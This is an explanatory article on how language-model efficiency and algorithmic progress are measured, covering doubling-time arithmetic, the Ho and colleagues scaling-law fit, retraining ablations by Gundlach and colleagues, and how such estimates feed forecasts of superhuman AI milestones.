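# Language model efficiency trends and their use in forecasting superintelligence

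## Efficiency, effective compute and doubling times

Language model efficiency is the performance a language model delivers for a given amount of a resource, such as computing power, money or energy. It has risen fast since the early 2010s, and each year developers need only a fraction of the previous year's computing power to reach the same performance. Researchers usually report how long efficiency takes to double, known as its doubling time, and published figures range from about two months to more than a year. Forecasters use these figures in estimating when AI will surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, so their estimates depend heavily on which kind of efficiency was measured.

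### How a language model uses computing power

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. It writes a reply by predicting one token after another. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

Training sets a model's parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token in many passages of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Inference means running the finished model. A developer pays for training once per model, and for inference every time somebody uses it.

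Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a little over 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists the model at 3.1 × 10²³. GPT-2, a year older, took 1.9 × 10²¹.

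The simplest measure of a model's performance is its loss. At each point in a text that was not in its training data, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is never fully predictable. The main alternative is to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers.

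### Spending, chips and algorithmic progress

A developer who wants a better model can spend more on computing, buy better chips, or find better methods. These three sources of progress grow at very different rates.

Progress in chips is usually measured against Moore's law. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts that Intel cofounder Gordon Moore saw the density of components on a chip doubling roughly every year and expected that to continue. Researchers today generally take the law to mean a doubling every two years, or growth of about 41% a year. AI chips have lately improved slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that their performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years.

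The cost of training frontier models has grown much faster, rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the chip figure (3.5 × 1.49) gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured for frontier language models since 2020. The match is rough because the chip figure covers a shorter period.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, not counting improvements in chips. New model designs, better training procedures and better data all contribute to it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho suspects that most of the gain comes from data, and so considers the name a bit of a misnomer. As *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains, if developers need half as much compute each year for the same performance, "effective compute" doubles every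 12 months.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Over the next two years, its training budget grows 3.5-fold a year, to about 12 times the original, and the computation each dollar buys grows 2.2-fold in total. Its next model therefore uses about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 27 times as many as the first. If methods also improve threefold a year, close to the halving of required compute every eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, efficiency rises ninefold over the two years. Effective compute is then about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 240 times the starting point. A laboratory still using the old methods would need that many actual operations to build the same model.

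Effective compute can't be calculated until someone chooses a measure of capability, because "the same performance" has to mean the same performance on a particular measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledges this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and adds that treating training compute as one number that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught".

The measured efficiency gain can also depend on which year's performance is the target. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance with the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 performance. On a chart of capability against training compute, with a line for each year's methods, the efficiency gain is the horizontal gap between the lines. The two comparisons give the same gain if the lines are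 parallel, but if the newer line is steeper, the gap widens as capability rises and the comparison at the 2024 level gives the larger gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that real gains do depend strongly on scale in this way.

### Efficient in what?

Models can also become more efficient in their use of resources other than training compute. Customers care about the price per token, and data-centre operators care about energy use. People who want to run a model on a phone or laptop care about its parameter count, which largely determines how much memory it needs. Some researchers track efficiency in parameters as "capability density".

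Each of these has its own doubling time, and improving one can make another worse. Suppose a developer halves a model's parameters and compensates by training it on four times as much text. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training compute doubles, but running the model takes roughly half as much compute because each token passes through half as many parameters. This would count as an efficiency gain in a study of inference but might well count as a loss in a study of training.

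Prices can also fall without any change to the model, because chips get cheaper or competition reduces profit margins. Energy per token can likewise fall because a new chip does more operations per joule. The measured rate also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024. These rates correspond to doubling times of 2.6 months and 7.1 months.

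Figures that happen to agree can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three published halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months describe three different things. The first two concern training, while the 7½-month figure concerns inference. The essay attributes that figure mostly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

### Converting annual factors into doubling times

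Some studies report a factor per year and others a doubling time, but the conversion is short. If efficiency grows by a factor f each year, then after t years it has grown by fᵗ. It has doubled when fᵗ = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln f = ln 2, so t = ln 2 / ln f years, or in months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln f

| Annual factor | Doubling time (months) | Total gain after three years |
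|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 | 27× |
| 4× | 6.0 | 64× |
| 6× | 4.6 | 216× |
| 10× | 3.6 | 1,000× |
| 16× | 3.0 | 4,096× |
| 60× | 2.0 | 216,000× |

The annual growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. A doubling time of eight months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.83× a year.

The table includes the right-hand column because doubling times make large disagreements look small. The doubling times for growth of 16× and 60× a year differ by only about a month, but after three years the outcomes differ by a factor of about fifty. Epoch AI's Ho gives a best guess of about 10× a year for software progress in training as a whole, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That is a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a range from 12 months down to 2.1.

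A doubling time can also be calculated from the total efficiency gain over a period. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, whose 2020 work on image recognition became a model for later studies, found that the compute needed to match the 2012 classifier AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in a little over seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, or one every 16 months.

When several sources of growth multiply together, the reciprocals of their doubling times add to give the reciprocal of the overall doubling time: 1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + … Ho and colleagues use this rule to combine separate gains in the use of parameters and of data. In the growing laboratory example, spending doubles every 6.6 months, chip performance per dollar every 21 months and algorithmic efficiency every 7.6 months, so effective compute doubles about every three months.

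### Straight lines and what they assume

Researchers plot quantities that grow by a constant factor on a logarithmic axis, because on an ordinary axis the curve soon runs off the top of the page. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If a quantity grows by a factor of f each year, it grows by fᵗ over t years. The logarithm of fᵗ is t × log f, which rises by the same amount every year, so the curve becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Fivefold growth a year, for example, is a slope of about 0.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year.

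Extrapolating such a trend to a date assumes that next year's multiplier will equal last year's, and therefore that whatever produced the growth will keep growing too. That assumption held for Moore's law for more than 50 years, but other trends have slowed quickly. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Extending the 2023 trend by two years would have given a figure nearly six times too high.

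Trends can also accelerate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an earlier publication of the AI Futures Project, says that limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment could slow the growth of inputs, while AI that speeds up AI research could push progress above the trend line.

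### Catch-up and frontier progress

In 2019 Hugging Face released DistilBERT, a version of Google's language model BERT compressed by distillation. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. But making it required an already trained BERT, and it did not advance the capabilities of the best models.

This is catch-up progress, the fall in the cost of matching a capability that some model already had. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods. The standard example is the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. It allowed developers to build better models than any before. One method can produce both kinds of progress. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* calls the two results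 the "access effect", which lets more developers train a model of a given quality, and the "performance effect", which lets every developer train a better model for the same money and so helps the largest spenders stay ahead.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates catch-up progress at 16× to 60× a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, including post-training. Such rates can help forecast how soon a new capability will spread. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nobody yet has a superintelligent model to distil, and a cheap copy of last year's best system may do little to improve on the current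 best.

### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model uses a more exact definition, which requires that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, a superintelligence's lead over the best humans be twice their lead over the median professional.

Forecasters often predict when AI will reach a milestone before superintelligence, such as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can take over AI research from humans. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts this at roughly the point where a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. A SAR might still be poor at law or medicine, whereas a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would match or beat the leading human specialists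 in almost every kind of intellectual work and could automate all white-collar jobs.

The choice of milestone can shift a forecast by years. In November 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues all expected a SAR to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave probabilities between 35% and 65% for TED-AI before 2028. Lifland's December 2025 forecast used a still earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole programming staff. Lifland gave a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of that milestone.

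Survey forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that broadly matches human abilities, also depend on the definition used. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

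## Statistical fits to published language-modelling results

Researchers first measured algorithmic progress on image classifiers. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated their 44-fold saving by counting the operations newer networks needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass.

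The 44-fold figure depends partly on how long AlexNet happened to be trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold and the doubling time about 18 months instead of 16. The method also misses the progress that first made a capability possible, because nobody trains old designs for long enough to reach new levels of performance. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown believed they had underestimated progress.

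In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu extended an existing data set of 124 image models and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from training compute, data and publication year. By their estimate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The halving time depended heavily on the target accuracy. It was 7.7 months for a target of 60% and 0.7 months for 88%.

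### From images to text

Ho, Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They gathered results for about 400 models from some 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They measured performance by perplexity on three public data sets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text.

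The fit required each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training data size, which the researchers had for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Of these, 103 were transformers. Most of the others were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Models from the same paper tend to share methods, so the main fit used at most three per paper, which removed about 50 models. The researchers also left out distilled and compressed models, which they expected to scale differently.

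### Adding time to a scaling law

The starting point is a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 alongside a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model and its training data become. The second and third terms are the errors from having too few parameters and too little data, respectively. The constants A and B set the sizes of these errors, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

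This law has no place for better methods. Ho and colleagues added them by letting each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass. In slightly simplified notation, their equation is:

L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years from a reference date to the model's publication, and g and h are the annual growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. A model published t years after the reference date performs as if it had e^(gt) times its actual parameter count N and e^(ht) times its actual data D. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h and doubles every ln 2/(g + h) years.

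The fit estimates the products αg and βh, and dividing these by α and β gives the rates g and h. In the final version, β is 0.030 and βh is 0.038, so h is about 1.27, meaning data efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year. The estimate of g is almost exactly zero. Together the two rates imply a doubling time of 6.6 months. In refits to resampled data, a higher g usually came with a lower h, so the data constrain their combined effect better than either rate alone, and the near-zero estimate of g does not show that all progress came from better use of data.

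### Choosing among 90 equations

Nobody knows the right form for such an equation, so Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions. In some, progress affected only parameters or only data. Others gave each data set its own constants or rates of progress, or let the exponents change over time. The versions also differed in how strongly they penalised large coefficients, a common guard against fitting noise.

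To compare the equations, the researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one language model from the data, fitted each equation to the rest and predicted the loss of the missing model, then repeated this for every model. Their preferred equation gives each data set its own A and B, shares all the other coefficients and sets E to zero. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another version predicted slightly better, but it had a separate rate of progress for each data set, and the researchers wanted a single rate.

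In cross-validation, the best average squared error without any time terms was 0.063, compared with 0.047 for the preferred equation. Giving transformers their own exponents, still without using dates, reduced the error to 0.057. More than a third of the improvement can therefore be obtained by distinguishing transformers from other models, without assuming steady progress.

The researchers used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in the doubling time. They drew 100 random samples from their data, allowing repeats within each sample, and fitted the equation to each one. A 90% interval contains the middle 90% of the resulting doubling times.

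### Why the published intervals differ

The headline halving time of about eight months has two published intervals. Epoch AI's summary gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, while Ho and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval from the same analysis, so the two must come from different analyses.

| Version | Equations used | Median (months) | 90% interval | 95% interval |
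|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred equation | 8.4 | not given | 4.5–14.3 |
| March 2024 | Ten best predictors | 7.8 | not given | 1.5–17.6 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 | 2.4–14.8 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | All main structures | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 | 0.9–24.6 |

The headline figures differ mostly because they come from different rows. Epoch AI's summary follows the March 2024 version, whose abstract used the interval for the preferred equation alone. That interval covers uncertainty from the limited sample, but not uncertainty about the equation's form. The NeurIPS abstract pools results across different forms.

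The researchers rechecked their data between versions and corrected errors, which shortened the preferred equation's median by more than two months. They also changed how they pooled results. The ten best predictors in the first version could include several near-copies of one equation, while the final version includes only one entry per structure.

The wider interval better reflects what can be learned from the data, because the form of the equation is unknown. It runs from about 1.5-fold to 64-fold per year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest values.

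### One pair worked by hand

The same quantity can be estimated without fitting an equation, by comparing two models with equal loss. Suppose a 2019 model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion tokens, and a 2022 model matches its loss with 500 million parameters and 15 billion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training took 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the older model and 4.5 × 10¹⁹ for the newer one, a ratio of 8. Since 8 is 2³, the required compute halved three times in 36 months, or once every 12 months.

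Comparisons of real pairs of models give very different halving times. Hernandez and Brown found that the 2017 transformer matched Seq2Seq, a 2014 recurrent network, on a translation test with 61 times less compute. That is 5.9 halvings in three years, or one every six months. Ho and colleagues compared models with about the same loss as Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and got a halving time of 11.7 months. When they used a later model, ALiBi, as the reference, they got 16.6 months. The March 2024 version of their paper gave figures from 5.9 to 14.9 months, depending on the reference model.

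They put little weight on these comparisons because few models match closely enough and the results depend heavily on the choice of reference. Still, the two comparisons in the final version imply that efficiency grew only 1.7-fold to 2-fold a year, against roughly threefold for the headline figure. Both rates fall inside the wide interval, but they give some reason to suspect that the true rate for these years was towards the slower end.

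### Dividing the credit

How much of the improvement is credited to better methods, and how much to the compute used for larger models and more data, depends on the order in which the two are added. In an invented example, more compute alone would cut perplexity from 100 to 50, better methods alone would cut it to 70, and both together would cut it to 35. If compute is added first, it is credited with 50 points and methods with 15. If methods are added first, they are credited with 30 points and compute with 35.

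The Shapley value, from game theory, settles this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the invented example, this credits compute with 42.5 of the 65 points (about 65%) and methods with 22.5 (about 35%).

Applying this to pairs of well-known models, Ho and colleagues credited 60–95% of the gains to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better algorithms. Algorithms account for about 24% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, but only 7% of that from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The researchers attribute the smaller share to accelerating spending on compute rather than to slower algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu had found a more even split for image models, with algorithms responsible for 25–70% of the gains.

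These shares come from the preferred equation's central estimates, with no allowance for uncertainty, and the researchers describe them as illustrative. A rougher calculation also gives compute the larger share. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023, efficiency rose 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for just under 60% of the growth in effective compute.

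### The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule

To estimate the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a factor to the equation that lowers every transformer's loss by the same proportion. The fitted reduction was 5.4%. Because loss falls slowly with compute, an older design would need 9.6 times as much compute to achieve the same reduction (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). This equals about two years of progress if the compute needed for a given loss halves every 7.5 months. The practical gain may be larger, because transformers also made it easier to use very large amounts of compute.

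The Chinchilla rule is a guideline for dividing a compute budget between parameters and data. Before 2022, developers mostly followed work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured large models trained on relatively little text. GPT-3 was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that smaller models trained on more text would perform better with the same compute.

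Calculating the gain from the Chinchilla rule requires no historical data. For each compute budget, Ho and colleagues calculated the lowest loss achievable under the Kaplan rule, then the compute needed to reach that loss under the Chinchilla rule. The Chinchilla rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model. The March 2024 version of the paper gave factors of 1.75 to 4, so Epoch AI's summary equates the rule to 8 to 16 months of progress. The revised factors correspond to only about two and a half to five months.

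### Was progress steady?

The equation has constant rates of progress built in, so the finding that compute requirements halve every eight months isn't evidence that the pace is steady. Erdil and Besiroglu said in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that they chose a constant rate because they had too little data to estimate anything more flexible.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of progress changed once, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the date of the change. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was slight for the other dates. They found no strong evidence of a speed-up and warned that they could easily have missed a moderate one with their data.

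New methods might instead help large models more than small ones, which would change the exponents in the equation. When the researchers allowed progress only through the exponents, the equation predicted about as badly as one with no progress, and they concluded that the effect was small. However, about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, well below the compute used for GPT-3, so the fit provides little information about larger scales.

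The researchers are cautious about the 22,000-fold figure for the same reason. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and they do not believe that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the next section covers, challenges the figure directly with retraining experiments.

### Separating date from scale

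Newer models are usually also larger, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of date. When they fitted only the non-transformer models, the 90% interval for the doubling time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative doubling time means that efficiency is getting worse, so that subset is nearly useless on its own.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points to a subtler source of bias. Laboratories in the same year differ in the quality of their methods, and they choose how much data to use knowing how good their methods are. If those with better methods use less data, because they can already beat their competitors, the fit will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate the effect of time, and so overstate progress. If the laboratories with the best methods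 also have the largest data sets, the fit will understate progress.

Whitfill ran simulations using the publication dates and data set sizes from the original study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when better methods were paired with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they were paired with more (a correlation of +0.5).

Whitfill roughly gauges the size of the error from the exponent β, which is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed but about 0.04 in the March 2024 fit. The rate of progress is βh divided by β, so an exponent nine times too small could make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting for this would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

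Selection probably can't explain the whole ninefold gap. By Whitfill's formula, it could do so only if, among models of the same year, one with ten times as much data had methods nearly eight times less data-efficient. The experiments also subtract the irreducible loss before measuring how fast the remainder falls, whereas the preferred equation sets that loss to zero, which by itself tends to make the exponent smaller. But this would shrink βh as well as β, and could leave their ratio about the same.

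Ho and colleagues explain the small exponent differently. In the range of compute where most of their models lie, curves with large and small exponents have similar slopes, so the exponent is hard to determine from the data. They also refitted the equation with an irreducible loss and got similar exponents and a halving time of 5.4 months. But the fit put the irreducible loss for WikiText-103 at almost exactly zero, which weakens this check because real text is never fully predictable.

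Even without selection, dividing by such a small number makes the result sensitive to small changes in that number. Between the two versions of the study, β fell from 0.040 to 0.030 while βh barely changed. The fall in β accounts for most of the drop in the preferred estimate from 8.4 to 6.1 months.

### Uneven tests

Papers do not all measure perplexity in the same way. Ho and colleagues list several differences that can matter:

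- Splitting words into smaller tokens cut the perplexity of one recurrent network by about 30%.
- Cleaning up formatting in the test text improved perplexity by about 10% in another case.
- Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a GPT-3 replica lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59.

The researchers reply that algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10% a year, which is more than changes in testing practices could plausibly contribute year after year. This is persuasive for gradual drift in those practices. A one-time switch is harder to dismiss, since a 30% drop equals more than three years of progress at that rate. The researchers accept that the change in tokens may have exaggerated the gains around the time of the first GPT models, but adding a term for vocabulary size left the halving time at 5.5 months.

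About 13% of the models had trained on the test text itself. Restricting the fit to the 85% that had trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text gave an estimate of 5.7 months, so this contamination does not seem to explain the result.

The definition of training data makes more difference. Some models were trained on the same text hundreds of times, but the main fit counts that text once. When Ho and colleagues counted every pass, the median fell to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single pass wherever a paper didn't report the number of passes, it fell to 1.7 months, with an interval that included negative values. They distrust these versions because a model learns less from the same text each time it is repeated. When they adjusted for this and kept the single-pass assumption, the median rose to 5.8 months.

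### What the data leave out

Predicting Wikipedia and newspaper text is a narrow test of ability, but it has the advantage that researchers have reported the same measure, perplexity, for many years. Ho and colleagues expect differences in perplexity to reflect real differences in capability. But perplexity doesn't directly measure how well a model writes software or does mathematics, which matters more for forecasts of AI research. The fit also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data.

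The estimate covers only pre-training. It excludes gains from post-training and from prompting a model to reason in steps before answering, so total software progress was probably faster than the fit indicates on tasks where those methods help. The data also end in 2023, before the first reasoning models, and later estimates mostly use benchmark scores instead of loss.

Ho and colleagues decline to extend the trend into the future. They write that progress could slow if researchers have already found the easy improvements, or speed up as investment grows.

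## Experiments that retrain models with and without an innovation

Statistical fits can't show which methods produced the gains, because any two published models differ in many ways. It is also hard to tell from these fits whether the gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an analysis of benchmark scores, could not examine this question because its starting models covered too narrow a range of training compute. Experiments can address both problems. In an ablation, researchers retrain a model with one feature removed or replaced by an older version, and measure how much worse it performs.

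For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies trends in AI and computing, retrained models with and without particular innovations. They wanted to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' fit implies.

### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about one fifty-thousandth the size of GPT-3. They trained it on web text, using 20 tokens per parameter. They then swapped out one component at a time and tried several learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) for every version.

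They measured efficiency by comparing how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them reached. That is a perplexity of about 200, so these were very weak models.

| Newer method | Older method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising each layer's inputs | Normalising its outputs | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
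| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

The combined gain from these innovations was smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" transformer, which reverts the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33 times. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that was standard before transformers. The predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

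Their explanation is that components work best with others of their own generation. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the 1.33-fold figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while individual runs give 2.7-fold.

Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from the literature. They allowed a factor of 3 for better data sets, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives 75.8. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is 290 times larger.

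### Two curves with different slopes

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. They fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each design reached at each level of compute:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute C grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. With the irreducible loss subtracted, each curve is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. The two transformer lines are almost parallel, so the modern components save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM's line is shallower, and the gap between it and the transformers widens as compute grows.

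The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose efficiency benefit grows with training compute. To match the loss of a Retro transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two, so it grows as C^0.33 and roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Its loss | Times more compute an LSTM needs |
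|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.72 | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.77 | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.14 | 280 |
| 10²² | 2.73 | 1,300 |

These figures are calculated from the published fits, with rounded exponents. Only the first row is within the range of the LSTM experiments. At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the decade's innovations together may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from Moore's law over ten years.

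### The accounting at 2023 scale

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023 training budgets, closes most of the gap. Because the gains multiply, the table uses logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total.

| Source of efficiency | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6× | 12% |
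| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The first row assumes a transformer trained with the Kaplan rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. The benefit of the Chinchilla rule also grows with scale at large budgets, so two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the log gain. Scale-invariant innovations give a 2.6-fold gain, which is close to the product of the 1.33-fold gain from modern components and the twofold allowance for mixture-of-experts.

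The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, smaller innovations they did not test or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. Multiplying the total by the factors they allowed at small scale, 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenisation, would bring it to about 16,000.

Such close agreement means little, because the total is extremely sensitive to the slopes. When the researchers changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold study, largely accepts the argument about scale but objects to "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude, over which the slopes might change.

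The LSTM's slope also depends on how well the researchers tuned the model. They found little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings could narrow the gap. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size. Their transformer exponent, however, agrees with an independent study that found values from 0.092 to 0.106.

The other rows are uncertain too. Ho and colleagues calculated a gain of only 1.6-fold from the Chinchilla rule at the scale of PaLM, where Gundlach and colleagues' formula would give well over tenfold. The figure for mixture-of-experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic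 progress in AI*, a LessWrong post announcing the paper, adds that mixture-of-experts models need more training tokens per active parameter than ordinary ones, so comparisons that give both the same number understate the benefit.

The split of the gain between scale-dependent and other changes is more robust than the estimate of the total gain. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the log gain throughout the 25% test, and if the mixture-of-experts advantage also grows with compute, the scale-dependent share would be larger.

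### Why there is no single doubling time

A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year, or a doubling every 11 months. The estimate for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a 20-fold gain over the same period, is about 1.3-fold a year, or a doubling every two and a half years. Both figures describe the same innovations, so a laboratory with a large budget got far more from them than one with a small budget.

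Even at a fixed scale, the estimated rate of progress depends on the dates chosen. The first version of the paper implied a 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought spreads this gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling time of about 13 months. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling time of 18 months.

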